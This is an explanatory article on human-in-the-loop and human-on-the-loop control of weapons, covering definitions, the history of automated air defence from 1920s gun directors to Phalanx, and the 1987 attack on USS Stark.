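# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of weapons

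## What does it mean for a person to be in, on or out of the loop?

A weapon has a human in the loop if it attacks a target only after a person orders or approves that attack. It has a human on the loop if it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The human is out of the loop if the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack. Armed forces have had weapons that can attack by themselves for decades. The US Navy put its first Phalanx, a gun that can find and fire at an incoming missile by itself, on a ship in 1980, according to *Losing Humanity* (2012). Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote that report to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

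The arrangement matters because an air-defence crew can mistakenly shoot at an airliner or friendly aircraft, or fail to stop a missile. Requiring a person's approval before the weapon fires helps prevent the first mistake but makes the second more likely. How worthwhile this trade-off is depends on how fast the missile flies, how well the machine distinguishes missiles from aircraft, and how people behave when they work with a machine that is usually right.

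### The control loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where the usual example is a thermostat. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and its sensor measures the room at 17, the thermostat switches on the heater because the room is three degrees too cold. This difference is called the error. As the room warms, the sensor takes new readings, and the cycle repeats until the error is gone. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action is measured and used to decide the next one. A heater on a timer has no such loop, because it runs for a set time whatever the room's temperature.

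A person who reads a thermometer and works the heater switch by hand, in place of the thermostat, is in the loop. If that person falls asleep, the room goes cold. A person who watches the thermostat do this job, ready to pull the heater's plug, is on the loop. The heating runs without their help, but if they sleep through a fault that leaves the heater on, the room overheats.

Engineers began studying people as parts of control loops largely because of guns. Young and Stark (1965), in *Biological Control Systems*, a review for NASA, traced the engineers' contribution back to the Second World War and to studies of how well a gunner could work as part of a fast fire-control system. (Fire control means the sensors and calculations used to work out where to point a weapon and when to fire it.) Their examples of a human operator in "a closed loop control task" include driving a car, landing on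 an aircraft carrier and aiming an anti-aircraft gun. Golmon (1969), in *Discussion of Manual Control Problems*, a NASA memorandum, described one version of the operator's job, in terms that would also fit the thermostat, as observing the error (the gap between a commanded state and the existing one) and correcting it.

They meant the comparison literally. Young and Stark credited Tustin, in 1944, with the first genuine attempt to describe a human operator by the theory of self-correcting motors, and they gave the general form that most later models took:

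H(s) = K · e^(−t_d·s) · (T_L·s + 1) / [(T_N·s + 1)(T_I·s + 1)]

The input is the error that the operator sees, and the output is how far the operator moves the control stick. Engineers use the variable s to describe how a system responds to quick and slow changes. K is how strongly the person reacts, t_d is a pure delay before the reaction, and T_N is the short lag of nerves and muscles. T_L and T_I are lead and lag times, roughly how far the person anticipates the movement or smooths it over, and people adjust them to the task. A leftover term, the "remnant", covered any stick movement that the formula did not account for.

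This formula represents the gunner as a slow and slightly noisy component, and it doesn't address whether the aircraft should be shot down. Control engineers considered a person to be in the loop if that person manually helped correct the gun's aim. In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person is in the loop if the attack waits for their decision, even if they never aim the weapon.

### The steps of an attack

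The two meanings differ because aiming is only one step of an attack. The full series of steps is called the engagement sequence, and a gun defending a ship illustrates how it works.

A radar first detects an object, then tracks it by joining successive echoes into a path with a speed and a direction. The next step is to identify the object as, for example, a missile, an airliner or a friendly jet, using evidence such as its speed, height, course, or whether it answers a coded radio challenge. A person or a computer then selects the object as a target, which means deciding to attack it. Selection is separate from identification, because a crew can recognise an enemy aircraft but have orders not to shoot. The gun then aims at where the object will be when the shells arrive, and fires. If the weapon is a missile, something has to guide it on the way. Finally, a person or a computer assesses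 whether the target is still flying, and if it is, the sequence returns to tracking and aiming.

The US Navy, quoted by Human Rights Watch, describes the Phalanx gun as performing its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". This is nearly the same series in fewer words. Selection is not listed separately, but it must happen somewhere between evaluation and engagement.

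A machine can take over any of these steps while people keep the others. A computer that aims better than a gunner takes the gunner out of the aiming loop of 1944 but doesn't change who decides to attack. When people talk about weapons today, "in", "on" and "out of" the loop refer to the decision to attack.

### Two ways of sorting weapons

Human Rights Watch divides robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon can "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "under the oversight of a human operator who can ...". A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. These terms were already in use. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2009 US Air Force plan which predicted that people would increasingly move from being in the loop to being "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain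 decisions.

The Pentagon sorts by who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Three categories follow from it:

- A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
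- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The directive replaced a 2012 version that used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops the word "human", but that the change makes no difference because the new text defines an operator as a person.

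Most writers match each loop term to a category of autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pairs "in the loop" with semi-autonomous, "on the loop" with supervised autonomous, and "out of the loop" with autonomous. Schmitt and Thurnher, two military lawyers who opposed the ban, do the same in *Out of the Loop* (2013). These pairings are good enough for conversation, but they fail in several places.

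The word "autonomous" causes the most confusion. The campaigners keep "on" and "out of" the loop apart, while the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. A gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches over it is therefore an autonomous weapon in official American usage. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, equates the Pentagon directive's definition of autonomy with "human out of the loop" and contrasts it with supervised weapons, although the definition covers both. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law journal *Just Security*, complained that no one can agree on what the term means.

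The schemes also differ over how much one human decision can cover. Under the Pentagon's definition, an operator must keep control over which targets a semi-autonomous weapon attacks, but the weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize those selected, determine when to fire and guide itself to the target in the final stage. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which locks onto a target that the pilot has identified and then attacks without further human involvement. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too broad to count. An officer who orders an attack on one column of ten tanks has therefore selected the targets, even if the missile determines which tank it hits. Sending a missile to look for any tank of that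 model would not count as selecting them. The campaigners' phrase "only with a human command" does not specify how many targets one command may cover.

Some weapons have a human supervisor in name but little effective supervision. Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with supervision so limited that the person might as well be absent. The Pentagon's category depends on a weapon's design, though its condition that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" suggests the same concern about ineffective supervision.

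Last, the campaigners don't count the simplest machines as autonomous. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist they rely on, calls a machine automatic if it carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car, and autonomous if it copes with an open and unstructured one. Human Rights Watch therefore treats Phalanx and similar defences as automatic. The directive's definition sets no minimum level of sophistication, so a gun with the single rule "fire at anything fast that is heading this way" counts as autonomous because it selects its own targets.

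### What happens if the operator does nothing

A simpler test, which avoids much of this, is whether the weapon fires when the operator does nothing. Suppose the weapon is switched on and an object approaches, but the operator doesn't act because of doubt, distraction or a broken screen. The weapon will not fire if the human is in the loop, but it will if the human is on the loop.

An earlier version of the directive contained an official form of the first rule. The US Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost contact with its operator, it must not select and engage targets that no operator had already selected. The condition about targets already selected matters because a fire-and-forget missile in flight will hit its target without further input from the pilot. The test therefore has to apply to the time before a person has made the decision.

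The test does not distinguish "on" from "out of" the loop, because the weapon fires in both cases if the operator does nothing. The difference is whether the operator could have prevented the shot by intervening.

An invented example shows what the settings change. An airfield has one radar and one gun. An object appears 6 kilometres away and flies straight at the airfield at 200 metres per second, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. The computer needs six seconds to track the object and label it hostile, based on its high speed, low altitude and failure to answer the radio challenge. The object might be a missile or a friendly jet with a broken radio. The gun can hit it once it comes within 2 kilometres, at second 20. From second 28, it is so close that its wreckage would strike the airfield even if the gun hit it.

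With the operator in the loop, the label appears at second 6 with a button to approve the attack. The operator has 22 seconds, until second 28, to press it, and the gun does not fire otherwise. With the operator on the loop, the label appears at second 6 with a button to stop the attack, and the gun opens fire 14 seconds later, at second 20. After that, the operator can cut the burst short but cannot stop shells already fired. These intervals of 22 and 14 seconds are the decision time, in which a person can still approve or stop an attack before it takes effect. With the human out of the loop, the gun also fires at second 20, but there is no button to approve or stop the attack.

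| Setting | If the operator does nothing | Who can cause a wrong shot | Who can cause a missed shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No shot | The operator, by approving it. A false label can mislead the operator but cannot fire the gun | The operator, by refusing or not answering; the machine, by failing to detect or label the object |
| On the loop | The gun fires | The machine, by selecting the wrong object, if the operator does not stop it | The machine, by failing to detect or select the object; the operator, by stopping a correct attack |
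| Out of the loop | The gun fires | The machine | The machine |

"The machine" is shorthand here. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that even a fully autonomous weapon involves people, who must program its limits and decide to use it in a particular place. Those people can cause either mistake in any of the settings, long before the object appears.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the effect of an operator's silence can be. In this example, the computer labels 50 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft hostile and recognises 950 of every 1,000 missiles. The operator fails to respond in time on one occasion in five, and judges correctly nine times in ten when they do respond. The gun hits whatever it fires at.

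In the loop, the operator responds to 40 of the 50 false alarms and wrongly approves four, so the gun shoots at four friendly aircraft in 1,000. On the loop, it also shoots at the ten the operator did not respond to, for a total of 14. Out of the loop, it shoots at all 50. More missiles get through, however, when the operator has more control. The computer overlooks 50 in every setting. In the loop, another 190 get through because the operator did not respond and 76 because the operator refused, for a total of 316. On the loop, the gun shoots down the 190, so 126 get through. Out of the loop, only the 50 that the computer overlooks get through.

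The two settings gave different results only when the operator did nothing. In those cases, the gun fired at ten friendly aircraft with the operator on the loop, and let 190 missiles through with the operator in the loop. If losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as missing a missile, the settings produce equal losses when there are 19 friendly aircraft for every missile. The gun should therefore wait for permission over a busy air route when attacks are rare, but not during a mass attack. This calculation assumes that the operator is equally alert and accurate in both settings, which there are good reasons to doubt.

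It also assumes that there is time to decide. Suppose a hill hides the object until it is 3.3 kilometres away. It then comes within range of the gun after six and a half seconds. The computer has already used six of those seconds, so the operator on the loop has half a second left. P. W. Singer, a writer on military robots whom Human Rights Watch cite, gave the same figure for overriding C-RAM, a version of Phalanx that protects bases on land from rockets and mortar shells. He concluded that the operator only exercises a veto. A US Army publication, by contrast, described an operator who certifies the target, which would put the person in the loop. If Singer is right about the half-second, the difference between certifying and vetoing matters less than the Army's wording would suggest.

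### One weapon, several settings

The gun in the example had the same hardware, radar and object-labelling software throughout, and only the effect of the button changed. Real weapons offer the same choice. Human Rights Watch describe Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, as sending a recommendation to an operator, who must decide at once whether to give the command to fire. Schmitt and Thurnher list it among the supervised weapons and add that it can run automatically on programmed limits or with an operator intervening. Both accounts can be true of the same battery, because its operating mode can change.

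Outsiders may be unable to tell which setting a weapon is using, or even which settings it has. South Korea installed a sentry gun, the SGR-1, along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. It can detect a person two miles away in daylight. A human is in the loop because the gun sends a warning to a command centre, where soldiers decide whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. But the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had reported in 2007 that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a soldier's decision. Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government at first made statements consistent with that report, but later changed its position and removed the statements from its websites.

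"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed. Because the same weapon can be used in more than one way, the Pentagon's directive classifies it by its most autonomous mode. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, even if its crew never intends to use the autonomous mode.

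## Why was air defence automated first?

Air defence was automated first because people could not do parts of it. Between the 1920s and the 1960s, machines took over calculating where to aim, which was too hard for people to do in time, and then tracking large numbers of aircraft, which was too much work for them. People kept deciding what to attack until missiles left them too little time to decide.

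A shell takes several seconds to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. If the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second and the shell takes 15 seconds, that point is 1,500 metres ahead of the aircraft.

Small errors grow over those 15 seconds. If the gunner overestimates the aircraft's speed by 3 metres per second, the shell arrives 45 metres too far ahead. If the pilot banks about six degrees into a gentle turn as the gun fires, the aircraft ends up about 110 metres to one side. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) counted a burst within 40 yards (37 metres) as a hit, so both shots would miss. Heavy shells also carried a time fuze, which the crew set before loading so that the shell burst after a chosen number of seconds. At a shell speed of 500 metres per second, a fuze error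 of a tenth of a second moves the burst by 50 metres.

The calculation is also circular. The gunner needs the shell's flight time to work out where the aircraft will be, but the flight time depends on where the aircraft will be. Suppose the aircraft is 6,000 metres from the gun and flying directly away from it at 100 metres per second, and the shell averages 500 metres per second. The shell would take 12 seconds to cover 6,000 metres, but by then the aircraft would be at 7,200 metres. The shell would need 14.4 seconds to reach that point, and by then the aircraft would be at 7,440 metres. Repeating the calculation gives 14.88 and then 14.98 seconds, approaching 15 seconds and 7,500 metres. By the time a person has worked this out on paper, the aircraft has moved and the answer is wrong.

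### Directors and the people inside them

A gun director is a computer that repeats this calculation continuously and sends the result to the guns. The Ford Instrument Company built one for the US Navy in 1925. It had 55,000 moving parts, according to Patriots Point's *Antiaircraft Gunfire Director*, and combined the calculating machinery and the tracking telescopes in one unit on the deck.

Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), a history of control engineering, describes how the Sperry T-6, a US Army director of about 1930, worked. Crewmen followed the aircraft through telescopes, which gave its direction and its angle above the horizon, and a separate range finder supplied its height. The machine reproduced the aircraft's movement on a small flat plan. It predicted the aircraft's future position by multiplying its speed by the shell's flight time and adding the result to its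 present position. The gun's elevation and the flight time came from metal cones, which machinists had cut to match the gun's firing tables. As a cone turned, a pin resting on it rose and fell to give the value. The director then used the new flight time to repeat the prediction.

The T-6 needed only three inputs, yet nine people operated it, not counting those at the range finder and the guns. Most of them turned a crank to match a pointer showing the current setting to one showing the value the machine had calculated. Sperry called these men "manual servo-mechanisms", a servo-mechanism being a motor that corrects its own error. The company maintained that the work needed little skill or judgement and that people were often more reliable than motors. Mindell doubts that the work was so mindless, because the measurements were jumpy and even an untrained operator could smooth them out or ignore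 an impossible value that might have jammed the gears. Sperry replaced most of the pointer-matchers with motors anyway, and the next model needed four operators.

The director automated only the aiming calculation. People still detected, tracked and identified the aircraft, decided whether to attack it, set the fuzes, and loaded and fired the guns.

### The flying bombs of 1944

Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. A V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that flew at about 380 miles per hour (170 metres per second), usually between 2,000 and 3,000 feet. V-1s took no evasive action, but British guns at first destroyed less than a tenth of those they engaged.

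Alexander gives several reasons in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The bombs flew too high for the light guns and too low for crews to swing the mobile heavy guns onto them by hand. The army had put the guns in the hills of Kent to protect their radars from jamming, but trees and buildings there blocked their view. British fighters also flew in the same airspace. Mindell notes that a battery could fire only after positively identifying the bomb, and only if no fighter was chasing it.

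Three new American devices addressed the technical part of the problem:

- The SCR-584 radar followed a target automatically once its operators had found one.
- The M-9 director worked out the lead electrically, in place of Sperry's metal cones, and sent the answer to guns that motors could turn.
- The proximity fuze, a tiny radar inside the shell, set off the explosion when the shell came near the target, so the crew no longer had to set a time.

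The proximity fuze removed the need to set each shell's fuze before firing, a task engineers had already begun to mechanise. Automatic fuze-setters were introduced in 1943. Early versions raised the heavy guns' rate of fire by about 50 per cent and later versions by over 250 per cent, according to a despatch printed in The London Gazette.

Separating the fighters from the guns was a problem of organisation. On 10 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, accepted a proposal from General Pile, who commanded the guns, to keep fighters out of the gun belt in Kent altogether. Geoffrey Ambler, a reserve officer, then worked out that the guns would do better on the coast, with fighters in front of them and behind. He and two colleagues convinced Hill, who on 13 July ordered almost 1,000 guns to move there. The new gun belt reached 10,000 yards out to sea and 5,000 yards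 inland. Fighters had to stay above 5,000 feet when they crossed it, and other aircraft above 10,000 feet, so the gunners could fire freely inside it.

Alexander reports that the guns had been destroying 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. In successive weeks after the reorganisation, the figure rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 per cent. These figures are higher than the guns' share of the whole attack because they exclude V-1s that the guns did not engage. Mindell puts the guns' share of the whole attack at 10 per cent in the month before the reorganisation and 34 per cent in the six weeks after it.

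It is hard to say how much of this was due to automation, because so much changed at once. Alexander cites an estimate that the proximity fuze alone was seven times as lethal to V-1s as the fuze it replaced. But the guns also had a clear view over the sea, the crews were gaining experience, and the engineers who had designed the radar travelled from battery to battery to adjust the equipment and train people. V-1s also suited the M-9, whose designers had assumed that an aircraft would fly straight and level. Bomber pilots had quickly learned not to, but the V-1 had no pilot and kept to its course.

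Machines now did most of the tracking, all the aiming calculations and the timing of the burst. People still searched for targets, chose when to attack, and loaded and fired the guns. They also had to choose between the radar and the optical instruments, because ground echoes, or two bombs close together, could mislead the radar. Engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories, who toured the batteries that summer, complained that this demanded too much concentration.

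Hill's order barred friendly aircraft from flying low in the belt, so a low, fast object there was almost certainly a V-1. This removed much of the need for gunners to identify targets one at a time, so they could decide much more quickly, even without a machine that could tell a bomb from a fighter.

### Wiener's attempt to forecast the pilot

Piloted aircraft were a harder target, and Wiener had been working on the problem since 1940. He treated the pilot's movements as a signal, like the current in a telephone line, and tried to forecast where it would go next. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) describes the result as a device to "characterize an enemy pilot's zigzagging flight" and anticipate the pilot's future position.

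The simplest forecast extends a straight line. If X(n) is one coordinate of the aircraft's position now, and X(n−10) is the same coordinate ten seconds ago, the forecast for 20 seconds from now is:

X(n+20) = 3·X(n) − 2·X(n−10)

This takes the aircraft's movement over the past ten seconds, doubles it, and adds it to the present position. It also triples any error in measuring the present position. Wiener's method used all the positions in between:

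X(n+20) = Y₀·X(n) + Y₁·X(n−1) + … + Y₁₀·X(n−10)

The Y values are weights. To calculate them, Wiener used recorded flights to measure how closely an aircraft's movement at one moment was related to its movement a few seconds earlier, then chose the weights that minimized the average squared error. He knew this was an imperfect goal for a gunner, since a shell that misses by 100 yards is as useless as one that misses by a mile, but it gave him a problem he could solve.

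With the engineer Julian Bigelow, he first tested the idea in a laboratory, where an operator chased a moving spot of light across a wall using controls designed to be awkward. The equipment predicted the operator's movements quite well. They then tried the method on the recorded tracks of two aircraft, courses 303 and 304, which the US Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board had supplied. In January 1943, Wiener reported how many hits each method would have scored over about 165 seconds of each flight:

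| Forecasting method | Course 303 | Course 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from a fixed starting point | 6 | 35 |
| Straight line from the position ten seconds earlier | 22 | 55 |
| Straight line from a fixed starting point, with its sideways error corrected statistically | 23 | 49 |

The statistical correction was a great improvement on the fixed starting point, but it scored 72 hits in total, compared with 77 for the simple ten-second rule. Wiener concluded that his methods offered no practical improvement. He thought this was mainly because a pilot has plenty of time to change course in the 20 seconds before the shell arrives. When a pilot deliberately evades fire, the case Galison's description suggests, Wiener judged the path too curved to be worth predicting, at least for heavy guns firing at aircraft above 10,000 feet.

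Two flights are not much evidence, and Wiener wanted tens or hundreds more before anyone built a predictor. The government committee paying for the work ended the project that month, so his machine never took over any part of the engagement sequence. In its foreword to his report, the committee also pointed out that if any predictor made the guns deadly against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight. Bomber crews sometimes had to fly straight, however, because bombsights such as the American Norden needed a steady approach to the target.

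Guided missiles get around the problem by correcting their course after launch, and from the 1950s they replaced guns for most air defence. Machines therefore handled guidance, a step ordinary shells don't have, almost from the start.

### Keeping track of hundreds of aircraft

Air-defence crews of the 1940s tracked aircraft by telephone and by hand, with one person reading positions from a radar screen and another marking them on a map or a transparent board. The more aircraft there were, the longer each report took to reach the board. If a report takes 30 seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres per second has moved 7.5 kilometres by the time anyone sees the mark.

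The US Air Force's air defence system, SAGE (Semiautomatic Ground Environment), began operating in 1958. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) describes a network that gathered radar data for large direction centres, where digital computers helped operators track, identify and potentially intercept hostile aircraft. The computer combined the radar reports into tracks and showed them on screens. An operator could point a light-sensitive "gun" at a mark on the screen to call up details about it.

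The staff identified aircraft largely by comparing their tracks with the flight plans that pilots had filed. When a track matched no plan, they could send a fighter to look. An officer assigned a fighter or a missile to the target, and the computer calculated a course to meet it. The computer could send steering instructions directly to a fighter's autopilot. Although the computer tracked the aircraft and did much of the guiding, people remained in the loop because they decided what each aircraft was and whether to attack it. A fighter pilot could also check the identification by eye. This was impossible when the officer assigned Bomarc, a pilotless missile that SAGE could steer towards a bomber.

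The US Navy tried its own version at sea in the early 1960s. The Naval Tactical Data System linked the computers of several ships by radio so that they could all work from one picture of the sky. In its early form, operators still spotted each echo on the radar screen and marked it with a cursor. The computer then moved the mark at the aircraft's estimated course and speed, and the operator corrected it when it drifted from the echo. The computer also compared the threats with the available missiles, guns and fighters, and recommended which weapon to use against each target. Officers could accept or reject the recommendation.

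A gun director calculates how to hit a target that someone has already chosen. Computer recommendations were a new kind of help because they affect which target is chosen. The officer still has to order the attack, but may be looking at a list ranked by a computer, with little time to question it.

### The sinking of the Eilat

On 21 October 1967, Egyptian missile boats off Port Said sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of its crew. It was the first ship sunk by guided missiles fired from another ship. A small, cheap boat could now destroy a much larger warship from outside the range of its guns.

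The attack also showed how little time a crew might have. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. In that time, someone has to notice it, work out what it is, decide to fire, and aim a weapon. If the ship's last defence is a gun with an effective range of 2 kilometres, it has less than seven seconds to hit the missile. Later anti-ship missiles flew only a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar for longer.

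A bomber flying at 250 metres per second takes more than an hour to cross 1,000 kilometres, so the people in a SAGE centre had time to check a flight plan or send a fighter to look. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time for such checks, so after 1967 navies turned to automatic close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, which even selected the target and left the crew on the loop.

### When the favourable conditions fail

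Short warning is the strongest reason to let a machine fire by itself, but it applies only to some attacks. When a crew has several minutes to identify an aircraft, automatic fire helps much less and removes the crew's chance to notice a mistake. The same ship may have to deal with both a missile that will hit within seconds and a slow aircraft that is hard to identify.

Speed also makes the target easier to recognise. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, so a computer can identify a threat fairly well from simple measurements of speed, height and direction. Telling a soldier from a farmer would be much harder. But a friendly jet returning to its ship also flies towards it at high speed. If the jet's identification radio has failed, the computer lacks one of the best pieces of evidence that it is friendly.

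The last condition is that few other people are nearby. This is usually easier to meet at sea than over a city, and it was one of the arguments for moving the guns in 1944. Ambler pointed out that over the Channel, shells would fall into the water and not on houses. But some danger remained. Alexander records that faulty proximity fuzes on the heavy guns sometimes shredded the tents of British gunners camped in front of them.

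Hill could keep other aircraft away by closing a fixed strip of coast, marking its seaward edge with buoys and ordering every pilot to stay above a set height. This is harder for a warship, which moves, often under airliner routes, and whose captain cannot give orders to airline pilots. The problem grows with the weapon's range. A gun that reaches 2 kilometres endangers few aircraft except those very close to the ship, but the missiles of systems such as Aegis and Patriot reach tens of kilometres, into airspace that airliners and friendly jets may be using.

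## How does Phalanx work, and what does its crew decide?

Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radars and computer on one mounting, and it can carry out the whole engagement sequence without help from the rest of the ship. Its crew therefore makes the most important decisions before a missile appears. They decide whether the gun may fire by itself or must wait for an operator, what speeds it treats as threatening, and which way the ship points. Once a missile is close, an operator can approve the shot or stop it, but has time for little else.

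The US Navy wanted Phalanx to shoot down missiles that had got past a ship's other defences. In 1975 it mounted a prototype on the hull of an old destroyer and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed all of them before they reached the hull, according to *Description for Phalanx* on NavWeaps, a reference website about naval guns.

### One engagement

Suppose an anti-ship missile is flying towards a frigate just above the waves. Phalanx's search radar picks it out from the sea and any nearby islands by filtering out echoes that don't move. Each sweep gives the missile's distance, direction, height, speed and course.

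According to public descriptions, the computer then treats an object as a threat only if it is getting closer, its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, and it is heading for the ship or able to turn and hit it. An object 9,000 metres away on a course 10 degrees to one side of the ship would miss by about 1,560 metres if it flew straight (9,000 × sin 10°). The computer can't dismiss it for that reason alone, because a missile could turn. NavWeaps reports that Block 1, which entered service in 1988, ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres.

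The mounting swings towards the most urgent threat. Later versions can make a half-turn in about two seconds. A second radar with a much narrower view then takes over the tracking. It uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the missile is approaching, and compares the echo's strength in several overlapping beams to find the missile's exact direction.

The computer still has to aim ahead of the target, as the gun directors of the 1920s did, but over a much shorter distance. If the rounds average 900 metres per second, they take about 1.7 seconds to cover 1,500 metres. The gentle turn that takes an aircraft 110 metres off its predicted path in 15 seconds takes it only about 1.5 metres off in 1.7 seconds. Phalanx therefore mostly avoids the problem that defeated Wiener, who had to forecast a pilot's movements 20 seconds ahead, although a missile that swerves hard can still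 throw off the aim.

The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, and the radar tracks both the rounds and the missile, a method called closed-loop spotting. If the rounds pass 2 metres to the left of the missile at a distance of 1,500 metres, the aim is off by about 0.08 degrees, and the computer moves it that far to the right. Phalanx can therefore make up for wind or a slightly misaligned barrel, whereas an ordinary director relies on its calculation being correct. The correction takes time to show, because about 125 rounds are already in the air when the gun moves.

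Closed-loop spotting improves the aim but does not affect which target the computer selects. If the computer has selected a friendly jet, the same corrections direct the rounds at the jet.

The gun stops firing when the computer no longer classifies the target as a threat, then moves to the next one. Block 1 also matches burst length to the type of target, which saves ammunition. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

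The final assessment can also go wrong. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The computer had correctly selected the drone the first time, but it treated the falling wreck as a continuing threat and could not account for the ship behind it.

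### What the crew sets beforehand

Operators control the gun from a panel near the mounting or from another in the combat information centre, the room where the crew follows the ship's sensors and directs its weapons. The gun has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target and opens fire, but the operator can override it and break off the attack. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to recommending fire, then waits for the operator to fire. The operator is on the loop in automatic mode and in the loop in manual mode. Neither term applies when the gun is in stand-by, because it cannot defend the ship until someone changes its mode.

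The crew can also adjust the minimum and maximum target speeds within limits built into the system. A higher minimum keeps the gun from firing at helicopters and other slow aircraft. With a minimum of 100 metres per second, for example, the gun would not fire at a friendly helicopter flying at 70, but it also would not fire at an attack drone flying at 50.

The gun's mounting turns about 150 degrees to either side, which leaves a gap of about 60 degrees behind it where the gun cannot shoot. If a missile approaches through that gap, the captain has to turn the ship early enough for the gun to fire at it.

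### What the system can't tell about an object

Phalanx doesn't use the coded radio challenge, so it can measure how an object is moving but can't identify who owns it. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass every test that a missile would. The crew may know that the jet is out of fuel and trying to land on a nearby carrier, or that its pilot has just spoken to the ship by radio, but Phalanx doesn't have this information. The crew's choice of mode therefore also depends on how much they think the missing information matters.

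Block 1B, a later version of Phalanx that became operational in 2000, has an infrared camera that lets an operator look at a target by day or night. The operator can often recognise a helicopter on the screen, but only if it is flying slowly enough to leave time to look.

### How much time the crew has

According to NavWeaps, Block 1 Phalanx in automatic mode ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. If the first warning comes from the gun itself, the operator has about 18 seconds to decide while a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the 5,500 metres in between. At 900 metres per second, the operator has about 6 seconds.

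The 3,600 metres looks too long at first, because the same page gives the gun's maximum effective range as 1,490 metres. A newspaper account from 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, likewise described the gun as destroying missiles within about a mile. Part of the difference arises because the missile keeps coming while the rounds are in the air. Assuming again that the rounds average 900 metres per second, a gun that is to hit a missile at 1,490 metres must open fire when a 300-metre-per-second missile is about 2,000 metres away, or when a 900-metre-per-second missile is about 3,000 metres away. The figure of 3,600 metres therefore fits fast missiles better than slow ones. Using the effective range changes the decision time only modestly for missiles:

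| Speed of the target | Decision time if the gun fires at 3,600 m | Decision time if the first rounds are to hit at 1,490 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, a slow drone | 110 seconds | 150 seconds |
| 300 m/s | 18 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 6 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 1,600 m/s | 3.4 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

The last speed is the top of the range for supersonic anti-ship missiles given in *Phalanx CIWS*, a history of the gun by the trade publication Defense Industry Daily. In three seconds, an operator can press a button but has hardly enough time to work out whether to do so. With a target approaching at 300 metres per second, an operator who is already watching the screen might have time to check with a colleague or notice that a friendly aircraft is due.

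These times apply to an operator who can stop an automatic gun. Manual mode is harder on the operator, because the recommendation to fire comes at about the moment an automatic gun would have fired, and any hesitation shortens the time left for shooting. If the recommendation comes when the missile is 3,600 metres away and the operator takes two seconds to respond, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers a sixth of that distance, and one travelling at 900 covers half. The gun could have fired 150 rounds in those two seconds.

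Another sensor can give a crew earlier warning, but this helps only if they use the extra time to get the gun ready, which the crew of USS Stark didn't do.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Both missiles hit the ship, which never fired a weapon, and 37 sailors died.

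Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted) found that Phalanx was in stand-by throughout the attack, not even in manual mode. The sailor assigned to operate it had left the combat information centre at about 20:50 to go to the toilet. He had a senior technician's permission, but neither of them told the officer in charge of the ship's defence. The first missile hit at about 21:09.

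The crew had plenty of warning that an aircraft was approaching. They detected the Mirage by radar at about 20:58, and at 21:03 an operator asked to send it a radio warning. The officer told him to wait. At about 21:05 the aircraft turned towards the ship, but nobody noticed the turn until about 21:07, when the first missile was already on its way. The first radio warning went out at about 21:08.

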